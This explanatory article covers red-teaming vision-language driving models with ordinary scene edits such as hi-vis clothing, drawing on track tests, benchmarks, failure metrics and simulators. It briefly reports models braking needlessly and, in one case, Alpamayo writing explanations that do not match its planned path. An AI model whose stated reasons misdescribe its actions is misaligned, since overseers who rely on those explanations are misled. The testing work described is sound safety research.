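# Red-teaming vision-language driving models with everyday changes to street scenes

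## Why ordinary street changes are used to test driving models

Vision-language driving models are neural networks that use camera images and text to determine how a car should move. Red-teaming such a model means searching for inputs that make it fail. One method is a scene edit, in which a tester changes a single thing in a simulated street, such as a pedestrian's clothing, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the car still drives safely.

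Motoring and insurance organisations have made similar changes on physical test tracks, using dummies in different outfits. Their tests used ordinary production cars not driven by vision-language models, but they show why even a change of jacket is worth testing.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

In 2026 the German motoring club ADAC ran night tests of automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. The six cars were the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to ADAC's press release, which Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung ran as *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten*, the testers began with an adult dummy and a child dummy in clothes without reflectors. For each car and scenario, they took the highest speed at which the car could still avoid the dummy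 as the reference, and then changed the dummy's clothes.

All six cars avoided the adult dummy when it wore an ordinary shop-bought hi-vis vest. Almost every car failed to recognise the same dummy in the standardised workwear that builders, paramedics and police officers wear, or recognised it far too late to stop. All six recognised the child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all of them failed when it had reflective clothing and a school bag. The Mercedes was the exception, but Heute.at's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that it warned late or braked only partially for the dummy in workwear.

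ADAC did not establish the cause, but it suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, an ADAC spokesman says its experts guess that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems, which would explain why work trousers cause problems and a vest does not. According to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, some of the six cars used cameras and radar and others used only cameras, so the fault is not limited to one type of sensor.

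These results warrant caution. dpa-AFX calls the test a spot check, and the press release gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs. The reference speeds were also at the limit of what each car could manage, where a small loss of performance turns a stop into a collision, so a repeat run in the original dark clothes might sometimes have ended in one too. This matters more for a car that braked slightly late than for one that never reacted. If the school bag appeared only in the reflective version of the child scenario, the test cannot show that the clothing alone caused the failure.

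An earlier American test has more detailed numbers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) covers three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Its researchers drove each car at 25 mph (about 40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track. They dressed the dummy in one of four outfits:

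- a black sweatshirt and trousers;
- a retroreflective jacket with black trousers;
- the black outfit with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that of roadworkers' clothing;
- a white sweatshirt and trousers.

They also varied the light on the crossing, from none to 10 lux to 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. The figures below are average speed reductions with low beams, so 100% means the car stopped.

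| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
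| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strips had the clearest effect. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for them under any lighting, and the Subaru's only collision in the study came in a run with them. Results for the other clothing were mixed. The reflective jacket helped the Mazda when the crossing was dark or dimly lit but hurt it at 20 lux. The white outfit made no difference to the Honda in the dark, produced its best result of all at 10 lux, and produced a worse one at 20. These results therefore don't establish that reflective clothing is generally bad for braking systems. The effect depended on the combination of garment, light and car, and a tester who had tried only one lighting level would have drawn a different conclusion about the jacket.

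IIHS could not explain why the strips caused two of the systems to fail. The strips help human drivers because, when worn on the joints, they move in the recognisable pattern of a person walking. The study used strips on black clothing, whereas roadworkers usually wear orange or yellow, so it did not test actual safety gear. ADAC's later workwear test partly fills that gap. Its results are fairly consistent with those from IIHS, since both tests found serious failures with outfits that had reflectors on the legs. But the Honda failed with the jacket, which had no reflectors below the waist, so low strips are unlikely to be the full explanation.

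All nine cars used conventional emergency braking, so none of these results is evidence about how a vision-language model drives. The method carries over to testing such models, as does the finding that making a pedestrian easier for people to see can make a machine less likely to stop.

### From camera image to planned path

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Typically, an image encoder divides each image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The language part of the model processes these lists together with the prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a dashboard camera frame and a question about what the driver should do, a VLM might answer that someone is about to step off the kerb and that the driver should slow down. A further step is needed to turn this answer into something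 the car can act on.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model that developers have extended to output actions, here a planned path or steering and speed commands. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The model takes in camera frames and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason that ties a driving decision to something in the scene, such as slowing because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. A second component, a diffusion decoder, then produces the path by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps until they form a trajectory that suits the scene and that the car could physically follow. This path is a series of positions for the next few seconds, which control software turns into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats with new frames.

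Either sort of model can be the one under test, and "driving model" covers both.

Clothing could affect a driving model in more ways than it affects an emergency brake. The model might miss the person, as ADAC suspects the braking software did. It might recognise the person but draw the wrong conclusion, for example by treating a hi-vis vest as a sign of roadworks and steering around a lane closure that does not exist. Or it might write a sensible reason and then output a path that does not follow from it. However, a VLM's training usually includes a very wide range of images of people, which may make it better than a braking system at recognising someone in unusual dress. The track tests cannot show which of these happens, which is a reason to test the models themselves.

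Scene edits are most informative when the model reliably handles the original scene. If a model usually fails on an unaltered street, its failure near a pedestrian in a costume reveals very little about the effect of the costume. DrivingBench suggests that this limit matters in practice. In its tests, general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving tried to control a real car, and one of 11 attempts reportedly succeeded, though 11 attempts are too few to rank the models.

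### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Testers can put a driving model through a scene in two ways, and the choice affects what a clothing change can reveal.

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for each recorded frame, and the tester scores the plan, often by its distance from the path the human driver took. The model's plan doesn't affect the next frame. This kind of test takes little compute and lets a tester check thousands of scenes quickly.

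Open-loop testing can mask a model's mistakes because every frame shows the result of the human driver's actions, whatever the model planned. Suppose the human driver saw a pedestrian and braked. A model that misses the pedestrian in one frame will next get the view from a car that is already slowing. It may then plan a gentle stop because the car is stopping, and still score well on average. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres every second, so braking half a second late adds more than 5 metres to the stopping distance. An open-loop average can hide that error, which on a real street could turn a near miss into a collision.

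In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car and so change the frames it receives next. If the model brakes late, the pedestrian is closer in the following frame. A rollout is one complete simulated drive of this kind. Closed-loop testing of driving models mostly takes place in simulators, where nobody gets hurt and the tester can restore the same street for each run. The ADAC and IIHS tests were also closed-loop, but they used real cars on a track, and a car that reacted late hit the dummy.

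Closed-loop tests take longer than open-loop tests, and a simulated street may not look enough like a real one. Small differences early in a drive can also grow, so two rollouts of the same unedited scene may end differently, particularly if the model has a random component such as a diffusion decoder. A single collision after a person's clothes are changed is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it. Testers need a paired comparison, which runs the same scenes with and without the edit and analyses the difference scene by scene.

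The two methods work well together. An open-loop test can quickly find edits that shift the planned path, and a closed-loop test can then show whether the shift leads to anything dangerous.

### How ordinary changes differ from corruption and attack

Researchers have several ways of making a driving model's job harder, and the results mean different things.

Image corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog remove information, usually across the whole frame. They are worth testing because real cameras get dirty and bad weather obscures the view. Heute.at mentions a separate ADAC investigation in which driver assistance systems reached their limits in dense fog and heavy rain. But some loss of performance is expected when there is less to see, and people drive worse in fog too. That explanation doesn't apply to a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, who is in plain view.

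In a deliberate attack, someone designs an input, such as an optimised patch or a misleading sign, to make the model commit a particular mistake. Testing with such attacks helps to show how badly a model can behave in the worst case. The danger on real roads depends on whether anybody has the motive and the means to carry out the attack.

Ordinary changes to a street scene happen without anyone trying to deceive the car. For example, a roadworker wears the trousers the job requires, or a child carries a reflective bag to school. In testing, a plausible edit is a change that could occur on a real street and that a careful human driver would handle. If the car fails after such an edit, the failure is hard to blame on bad visibility or sabotage.

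These changes matter largely because they are common. People who work on roads wear reflective clothing every day, close to passing cars, whereas an attack requires an attacker. Cars also have to cope with this clothing because safety bodies cannot sensibly tell people to stop wearing it. ADAC still recommends it after its own test, because human drivers see the wearer so much better that the benefit clearly exceeds the risk of a braking system error.

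Standard tests can miss the problem because they keep the clothing constant. In IIHS's regular evaluation, where the CR-V had earned the second-highest night-time rating, "advanced", the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. Auto.cz notes that Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, does not vary pedestrians' clothing either. A good rating in such a test is a fair measure of a car's performance with that outfit, but performance with other outfits can differ widely.

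Training data has a similar gap. A driving model learns largely from recorded driving, which consists mostly of common situations. Each part of a difficult scene may appear regularly in the recordings while the combination is nearly absent. As an invented example, suppose one pedestrian encounter in 100 involves reflective workwear, one in 20 happens on an unlit road, and one in 50 has the person half hidden by a parked van. If these are independent, all three occur together once in 100,000 encounters. A developer could collect a great deal of video and have only a handful of examples, while a large fleet would meet the same combination regularly.

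The IIHS figures suggest that combinations of changes are worth testing, since the jacket's effect on the Mazda reversed when the light changed. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four outfits and three lighting levels make 12 conditions per car, which a team can test on a track. Ten street features with five possible values each make almost 10 million, so testers have to choose which changes are worth making.

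## Choosing the changes and defining a failure

Before running a test, a tester has to write down which changes to allow and what the car should do after each one. If a change causes a crash that no driver could have avoided, the crash reveals nothing about the model. Slowing down counts as a mistake only if the tester has already decided that the car should keep going.

### Writing down an edit

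A scene edit can be written as a short instruction with slots to fill. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which presents an image editor for driving scenes, uses four actions: insert, delete, modify and replace. Each instruction names a subject, such as a person or a car, and, where necessary, a new appearance from a fixed list. Clothing options include colours and words such as "casual", "formal", "summer" and "winter".

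Testers can also change vehicles and roadside objects. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to park cars at odd angles, cover stop signs with snow or stickers, and remove the warning sign from a construction site.

A driving test also has to specify where the object is, since a vest on the pavement 40 metres away is a different problem from the same vest 10 metres ahead in the lane. *SparseWAM* (2026) classifies a scene as car-following if another vehicle is 5 to 30 metres ahead in the same lane, and as open road if no labelled road user is within 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. It removes the lead vehicle only in car-following scenes and inserts a pedestrian only in open-road scenes.

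Distance can also be set by travel time. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts a pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded drives, at the point the test car's front bumper will reach 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. A crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and reaches that point at the same moment as the test car. In two seconds, a car at 40 km/h covers about 22 metres and a car at 10 km/h covers less than 6, so a test at a fixed distance would be much harder for the faster car.

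An entry for a hi-vis test might therefore read: "Modify the adult on the kerb two seconds ahead. Change the dark jacket to an orange hi-vis vest. Keep the person's posture and path, the lighting and the traffic the same." The last instruction is easy to break by accident, as ADAC may have done with the child dummy's school bag. Gerstenecker and colleagues guard against this by pairing each of their 100 altered routes with a normal one that has the same road layout, starting points and traffic.

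In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a VLM looked at 1,000 scenes and proposed a usable edit for 615. Of these edits, 382 involved traffic lights and 159 added or removed a pedestrian. A single average over these edits would mostly reflect how a model responds to traffic lights, so it makes sense to report each type of edit separately.

### Deciding whether an edit is plausible

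For an edit to be plausible, the object must exist, obey physics and fit the place, and a careful driver must be able to handle the scene.

Hi-vis vests and costumes both exist on real streets, the costumes at least around carnivals and Halloween. One *Fail2Drive* scenario is more doubtful because it blocks the road with a large wall, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it. Somebody could build such a wall, and a careful driver could stop for it, but hardly anyone will ever meet one. A crash into it is therefore closer to a successful attack than to a failure on an ordinary street.

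Physical plausibility matters most for things that move. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues generate aggressive manoeuvres by other vehicles, such as sudden cut-ins. They run each candidate path through a simulated controller and a model of how a vehicle steers to ensure that a vehicle of that size could drive it. Similarly, a pedestrian needs a believable walking speed and feet that stay on the ground. The rendering needs a separate check that the edited image looks right.

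An ordinary object can still be in a strange place. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that used patterned clothing to make a simulated car hit pedestrians. The pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, facing the car, and did not move as it approached. This was unrealistic and made the pattern look more effective than it was. In the paper's own experiments, a single person standing still at the roadside did not make the whole driving system fail.

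For the last check, suppose a car travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, and an obstacle t seconds ahead is vt away, so the car can stop in time only if t is greater than v/(2a). Theodoridis and colleagues take 8 m/s² as the hardest braking a passenger car can manage on a dry road. At 40 km/h this gives a limit of about 0.7 seconds, so the car can stop for a pedestrian one second ahead but not for one half a second ahead.

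That calculation assumes the brakes go on immediately. If a human driver takes a second to react, the limit rises to about 1.7 seconds, and only the two-second placement of the four in *ReactBench-AD* would be fair at that speed. Which limit to use depends on whether the standard is a careful human or the best a machine could do.

Another way to check that an altered scene is still passable is to test whether a car can drive through it. Gerstenecker and colleagues use a rule-based expert, which successfully completed 95.3% of the altered routes, compared with 97.0% of the normal ones. Xu and colleagues discard any scene that the car could not get through safely by following its original path. These checks work well for blocked roads and cut-ins but are of little use for changes in clothing. The rule-based expert gets the position of every object directly from the simulator, so a pedestrian's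 costume cannot affect its driving. For a change of appearance, a better check is to show the scene to a few people and ask whether they can see a pedestrian.

### Deciding whether the right action changes

The most important choice is whether the edit should change what the car does. A pedestrian in a costume is still a pedestrian, so the car should treat them the same as one in plain clothes. It should brake if they are crossing and drive on if they are standing on the pavement. Testers should therefore compare the edited scene with one showing a plainly dressed pedestrian in the same place, not with an empty road.

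*Fail2Drive* includes both kinds of case. Some scenes add things that should not matter, such as a construction cone in the next lane or a crowd standing safely on the pavement. Others replace a crossing pedestrian with an animal, and the car should still slow down.

Other edits obviously should change the car's action. The car should stop if the tester turns the light from green to red or puts a person in its lane, and it often has reason to speed up if the tester removes a slow vehicle ahead.

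Weather and lighting are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about them. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) counts it as a fault if a VLM's answer stays the same after rain, fog or snow appears, because poor visibility should affect how a car drives. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, darken images to look like night and count any resulting change of plan as a fault, because the road and the people on it are the same. Both positions have some merit, since a careful driver might well slow down a little in the dark. The label "may slow down, must not speed up" might be more useful than "same" or "different".

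### A hi-vis vest in three situations

A hi-vis vest is harder to label than a costume because it can indicate the wearer's job. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019), a review of how automated cars detect pedestrians and cyclists, warns that people other than police officers, construction workers and cyclists also wear such clothing. A car could therefore mistake a passer-by's hand movement for a signal. The review also distinguishes advisory gestures, such as a cyclist indicating a turn, from directions that a driver must obey, such as a traffic officer's.

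Suppose first that the wearer is walking home from work. The vest should not change what the car does. Hitting the person at a crossing would be a missed hazard, and stopping abruptly while they walk along the pavement would be an overreaction.

Suppose the person in the vest is mending the road, with a van and some cones beside them. A careful driver would probably slow down and leave extra room, because someone absorbed in their work may step back into the lane. But the van and cones justify that caution as much as the vest does, so a tester who adds all three at once cannot tell which one changed the car's plan. It is better to keep the van and cones in both versions and change only the clothes. The right action is then almost the same in both, since a person working among cones needs the same room in any outfit.

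In the third situation, the wearer is directing traffic, and the car has to do what they indicate. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation in SemanticPlan, a set of more than 230 closed-loop scenarios based on recorded drives. Language models control some of the people and vehicles around the car. Traffic police direct vehicles to stop in one type of scenario and to change lanes in another.

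The score for these scenarios is progress × (1 − penalty). Progress counts only up to the first safety violation, and the penalty is zero only if the car follows the instruction. Where the right response is to stop, Gu and colleagues adjust the car's goal so that waiting in a safe place counts as completing the task. Otherwise, a car that correctly stopped would get a lower score for making less progress.

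Gu and colleagues tested three planners on a wider group of scenarios that includes the police ones. A simple rule-based planner had an average penalty of 0.574. Adding a language model to make decisions such as changing lanes lowered the penalty only slightly, to 0.561. When the language model could also stop the car, the penalty fell to 0.146, but progress fell from 0.600 to 0.395, so this planner broke fewer rules partly because it didn't drive as far.

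SemanticPlan tests how a planner responds to a gesture described in text, not whether it can recognise a police officer. It gives planners short descriptions such as "waving to stop a car" instead of camera images, and it leaves out scenarios that depend mainly on appearance. A hi-vis test also has to check whether the model can work out from the image who is signalling and whether the signal applies.

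A tester can vary the clothing and the gesture separately, which gives four versions of a scene. With no gesture, the right action is the same whether the person wears plain clothes or a police uniform with a hi-vis jacket. If the uniformed officer clearly signals the car to stop, it must stop. The same signal from someone in plain clothes is ambiguous, because they might be hailing a taxi or warning of a crash ahead, so a fair test would accept more than one response. A raised hand from someone in an ordinary vest is also ambiguous. Uniforms differ between countries, so the tester should use one that matches the scene's location.

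### What counts as a failure

Even a collision, the most obvious failure, needs a careful definition. Theodoridis and colleagues count only collisions that are the car's fault, and they treat any sideways contact with a pedestrian as the car's fault. They check for contact 100 times per second. Driving models often give planned positions only twice per second, and a car at 40 km/h moves more than 5 metres between those positions, so its planned path could pass through a pedestrian without any listed position touching them. When the car hits the object whether or not it reacts, they compare the speeds at contact, because late braking can still make a crash less severe.

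Counting near misses requires a threshold. Yang and colleagues set theirs at a gap of 1 metre, after subtracting 1 metre for half the car's width and 0.4 metres for the pedestrian's body. They also report how often the time left before reaching the pedestrian falls below 1.5 seconds. Other thresholds would give different counts, so testers should choose theirs before they see any results.

Leaving the road counts as a failure even if the car avoids hitting the pedestrian, because there may be people on the pavement too. On scenes with a suitable map, Theodoridis and colleagues multiply the collision result by a measure of whether the car stayed on the drivable surface, so a plan has to pass both to score well.

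A tester can detect needless braking only in scenes that give the car no reason to brake. In the *Fail2Drive* scenes with irrelevant objects, two of the models drove about 10% slower on average. These were SimLingo, a VLA, and PlanT 2.0, a planner that gets object positions from the simulator. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. Overall scores for these scenes remained high, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have missed most of this behavior. Needless braking is dangerous as well as annoying because a following driver may not expect it.

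Models that explain themselves can also give a wrong reason. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) has an example from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model. On the original image, the model wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left of the lane. On an edited image, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The planned path was about the same both times, so at least one of the explanations was wrong. Wrong explanations don't endanger anyone directly and should be counted separately, but they matter to anyone who uses them to check what the model is doing.

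### Scoring missed hazards and overreactions separately

A model can easily avoid one kind of error by committing the other. It will never brake needlessly for pedestrians if it ignores them all, and it will rarely miss one if it brakes for everything.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that braking response alone can be a misleading measure of whether training worked. Its test scene has a pedestrian dummy and a vehicle that blocks the view, and its control scene has only the vehicle. Extra training raised one model's braking response from zero to 0.640 with one method and 0.439 with another. But the model's rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 1.000, the maximum, so it was still braking even without the dummy.

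Yang and colleagues developed a separate measure for each error. They take real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, digitally remove the pedestrian, and check the edits with a separate detector. Each driving system then plans a 2.5-second path for both versions of the frame.

The researchers next check whether the system needed to react to the pedestrian. They compare the path it planned without the pedestrian to the pedestrian's actual path in the recording. If the two paths come within 1 metre of each other, the system needed to react. Otherwise, its plan should be the same with or without the pedestrian.

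Hazard sensitivity (HS) covers the frames that needed a reaction:

HS = ¼ × [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

Each Δ is the value for the path planned with the pedestrian visible, minus the value for the path planned with the pedestrian removed. The terms are:

- A is 1 if the path never touches the pedestrian, and 0 if it does.
- C is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian in metres, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.
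- T is the time until the car first comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian, as a fraction of the 2.5 seconds. It is 1 if this never happens.
- S is the average gap over the whole path, with anything over 10 metres counted as 10. The tanh function squeezes the change in S to between −1 and 1, so that it cannot swamp the other terms.

HS therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that seeing the pedestrian made the plan safer. In an invented example, the path planned without the pedestrian would hit them, first coming within 1 metre of them after 1.2 seconds. With the pedestrian visible, the car comes within 1 metre after 1.5 seconds but stops 0.6 metres short, and the average gap grows by half a metre. The four terms are then 1, 0.6, 0.12 and 0.46, and HS is about 0.55.

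Specificity (SP) covers the frames that needed no reaction:

SP = exp(−D / 0.5 m)

D is the average distance between the two planned paths. SP is 1 when the paths are identical, 0.8 when D is 11 centimetres, and 0.37 when D is half a metre.

A system that cannot detect pedestrians plans the same path in both versions of every frame. Every Δ is zero, so its HS is 0. D is also zero, so its SP is 1, a perfect score. Averaging the two scores would give it 0.5, the same as a system with an HS of 0.2 and an SP of 0.8, even though the second system sometimes reacts usefully. This calculation assumes that identical input gives an identical path. A random component could change even a blind system's path, so Yang and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive, one of their systems, the same random numbers for both versions.

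The tests covered six systems, three vision-language-action models (VLAs) and three planners without a language model, using frames from Boston and Singapore. Planned distance is measured relative to how far the human driver went.

| System | Type | Planned distance | Hazard sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Planner | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| LTF | Planner | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
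| DiffusionDriveV2 | Planner | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| SimLingo | VLA | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

Yang and colleagues set reference values of 0.15 for hazard sensitivity and 0.8 for specificity. None of the systems reached the hazard sensitivity value, and only Alpamayo 1.5 reached the specificity value. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 on hazard sensitivity.

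Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo have nearly the same hazard sensitivity but behave very differently. Alpamayo's scores are close to those of a blind system. SimLingo's plans changed a lot when the pedestrian disappeared, even when the pedestrian didn't matter, but the changes did not make it safer. In a second set of 246 scenes, its plan moved closer to the pedestrian in 32 and further away in 13. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, so some of this behavior may come from the switch to real images.

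A collision count alone doesn't show whether a model notices pedestrians. With the car's speed set to 8 m/s, DiffusionDrive's path hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases and AutoVLA's in 32.1%. With the pedestrian removed from the image, their paths crossed the same spot at similar rates, 9.2% and 29.8%. DiffusionDrive avoided pedestrians mostly because it planned to drive only half as far as a human would.

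Yang and colleagues got a more direct figure from the second set of scenes, running each of the 246 scenes at three speeds on all six systems. In 787 of these cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within 1 metre of the pedestrian. The researchers counted a response as real avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the path by at least half a metre on average and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) met both conditions.

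Darkening the image moved every system's plans more than twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. Three systems also planned to go faster in the dark: DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%. Even someone who thinks a car should adapt to the dark would call speeding up a failure. The darkening was an image filter, though, so real night scenes may have a different effect.

These results are good evidence that the systems' immediate plans barely respond to pedestrians, but weaker evidence about what would happen on a road. The tests were open-loop, so they did not count braking that would have come a moment later. For the VLAs, which can use several cameras, the researchers edited only the front view and left out frames where the pedestrian appeared in another view. Measuring hazard sensitivity well also takes hundreds of suitable frames, so small differences between systems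 are unreliable.

To use these measures for clothing, a tester needs three versions of each scene: one without the pedestrian, one with the pedestrian in plain clothes, and one with the same pedestrian in a costume or vest. If hazard sensitivity is lower for the costume than for plain clothes, the costume is causing missed hazards. Where no reaction is necessary, a difference between the plans for the plain-clothes and costume versions is an overreaction. But a costume could appear harmless because the model doesn't react to pedestrians at all, so the tester first has to find scenes where the model reacts to the person in plain clothes.

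## Making the change in a simulator

After writing down an edit, a tester has to produce two versions of the scene that differ only in that edit. The three main ways to do this are swapping a 3D model in a game engine, changing an object in a street reconstructed from real recordings, and having a generative model edit or create the video. The more realistic methods usually give the tester less control over the rest of the picture. Changing a pedestrian's dark coat to a hi-vis vest is a good way to compare the methods, because the change is so small that an accidental difference elsewhere could easily matter as much.

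### Swapping a 3D model in a game engine

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which studios also use for video games. Every car, tree and pedestrian is a 3D model with a position, and the engine calculates from the models and the lights what the camera would record. To make the vest edit, the tester would:

1. copy the 3D model of the pedestrian in the dark coat;
2. change the clothing on the copy, leaving the body and its walking animation alone;
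3. put the copy at the same starting point and give it the same path;
4. run the scene once with each pedestrian.

The road, the traffic, the weather and the pedestrian's movements can all stay the same, apart from any randomness in the simulator. Picking another character who already wears a vest would be quicker, but that character might also be taller or walk differently. If the car then drove differently, the tester could not tell which difference was responsible.

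The engine draws each frame from wherever the car currently is, so CARLA works well for closed-loop tests. The main drawback is the human work involved. *LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulators like CARLA rely on handmade 3D models and on scripts that engineers write for each scenario. Once someone has made the vest, though, reusing it in another scene takes very little work.

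CARLA's streets look like a video game, so a driving model that learned from real footage may drive oddly there regardless of what the pedestrian is wearing. *Cam2Sim* (2026) presents a tool that rebuilds real recordings as more realistic CARLA scenes, but it leaves the reconstruction of moving objects to future work.

The vest's reflective strips need particular care because they send light back towards its source, which makes them shine brightly in a driver's headlights. Ordinary game-engine materials scatter or mirror light, so a strip painted silver would look dull at night. Strips like these had the clearest effect in the IIHS track tests, so a tester who left out their shine might miss the cause of the failure.

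### Changing an object in a reconstructed street

AlpaSim is an open-source simulator for closed-loop driving tests, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*. It normally gets its camera images from NuRec, NVIDIA's software for reconstructing real streets.

NuRec uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs called Gaussians. The software adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until images rendered from the recording car's positions match what its cameras recorded. It can then render the street from nearby positions where that car never went. During a rollout, the driving model plans a path, AlpaSim moves the simulated car along it, and NuRec renders the next frames from the new position.

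He and colleagues use the same kind of reconstruction in LangDriveCTRL, an editor that follows written instructions. Their software separates the Gaussians of the static background from those of each moving object. To remove an object, it deletes that object's Gaussians. To insert one, it generates a 3D model from a text description, scales it and turns it to face the right way. To replace an object, it does both, and the new object follows the old one's path.

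A tester can also take the new object from another recording. In Radiance Fields' *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun says the company can rebuild a vehicle or pedestrian from several views and put it back in the same place or into a different scene. *Asset Harvester* (2026) describes the tool NVIDIA uses for this, which also has to fill in the sides that the cameras did not record. *RECAST* (2026) does something similar from a single view and tests the result with a planner driving in closed loop, but only for vehicles.

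For the vest edit, the tester could replace the original pedestrian with one reconstructed from a recording of someone in a vest. This would change the person as well as the clothing. Recolouring the Gaussians of the original coat would keep the same person, but might not reproduce thin reflective strips well.

A reconstructed street looks very much like the original footage near the recorded path, but further away the images can become blurred or have parts missing. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measured this by saving the paths that cars took in closed-loop tests and replaying them through the renderer. NuRec's images became much less realistic as the car moved away from the recorded path. This is awkward for red-teaming because a car that swerves around a pedestrian gets worse images when its behaviour is most interesting. Pedestrians are also hard to reconstruct because their arms and legs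 move.

Reconstruction requires synchronised footage from several cameras and computing time for each scene. The version by He and colleagues took about two hours per scene, although the tester can reuse the result for any number of edits. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* reconstructs a 10- to 20-second scene in about 1.5 seconds. *Instant NuRec* (2026) tested five configurations of driving software on both the fast and the slow reconstructions of 140 scenes, six times each. The configurations ranked in the same order with both methods, which suggests that the fast one is useful for choosing between models but does not show that a small change of clothing would have the same effect in both.

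### Editing or generating the video

A generative video model usually works by diffusion, gradually refining random numbers into video, much as Alpamayo does to produce its path. It can add believable lighting and movement without anyone building a 3D model, but it may redraw the whole picture, including parts the tester wanted to keep unchanged.

LangDriveCTRL combines this with reconstruction. After changing an object, it renders a rough video and passes it through a diffusion model to make the lighting more natural. This can undo part of the edit. In one example, a yellow taxi lost its roof light, and a vest's reflective strips could easily disappear in the same way. In a test of inserted and replaced objects, the rough videos matched the requested appearance 87.7% of the time, but only 65.5% of the time after one pass through the diffusion model. He and colleagues then had a VLM review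 each video and adjust the settings for another attempt, which raised the figure to 85.3%.

Editing an 8-second clip took 17.1 minutes on one graphics processor, in addition to the two-hour reconstruction. Ten edits to one scene would take nearly five hours, including the reconstruction.

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, present CompoSIA, which can change an object's appearance using one reference picture. The process has four steps:

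1. The tester provides the picture and a 3D box showing the object's size, position and direction in every frame.
2. The software pastes the picture into the box's position throughout the clip.
3. During the early, noisy steps of generation, it keeps putting the pasted picture back so that the object takes on the right appearance.
4. It then stops, and the model spends the remaining steps fitting the object naturally into the scene.

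The object may lose its resemblance to the picture if the pasting stops early, or keep the picture's pose instead of turning naturally if it stops late. For the vest, the tester would supply a picture of a person wearing one, so the face, trousers and build could change too.

*HorizonComposer* (Soroco, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor for weather, season and time of day. It is not designed to change one person's clothes, but a tester could use it to put both versions of a vest scene into fog or darkness. This would be useful because the effect of clothing in the IIHS tests depended on the light.

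These three editors produce a finished clip, so they are suitable only for open-loop tests.

OmniDreams, by contrast, generates video during a closed-loop test, replacing NuRec in AlpaSim. It starts from one real image, a text description of conditions such as the weather, and a simple map that shows lane lines and represents road users as boxes. After the driving model chooses a path, AlpaSim updates the map, and OmniDreams generates the next short group of frames from the updated map and earlier frames.

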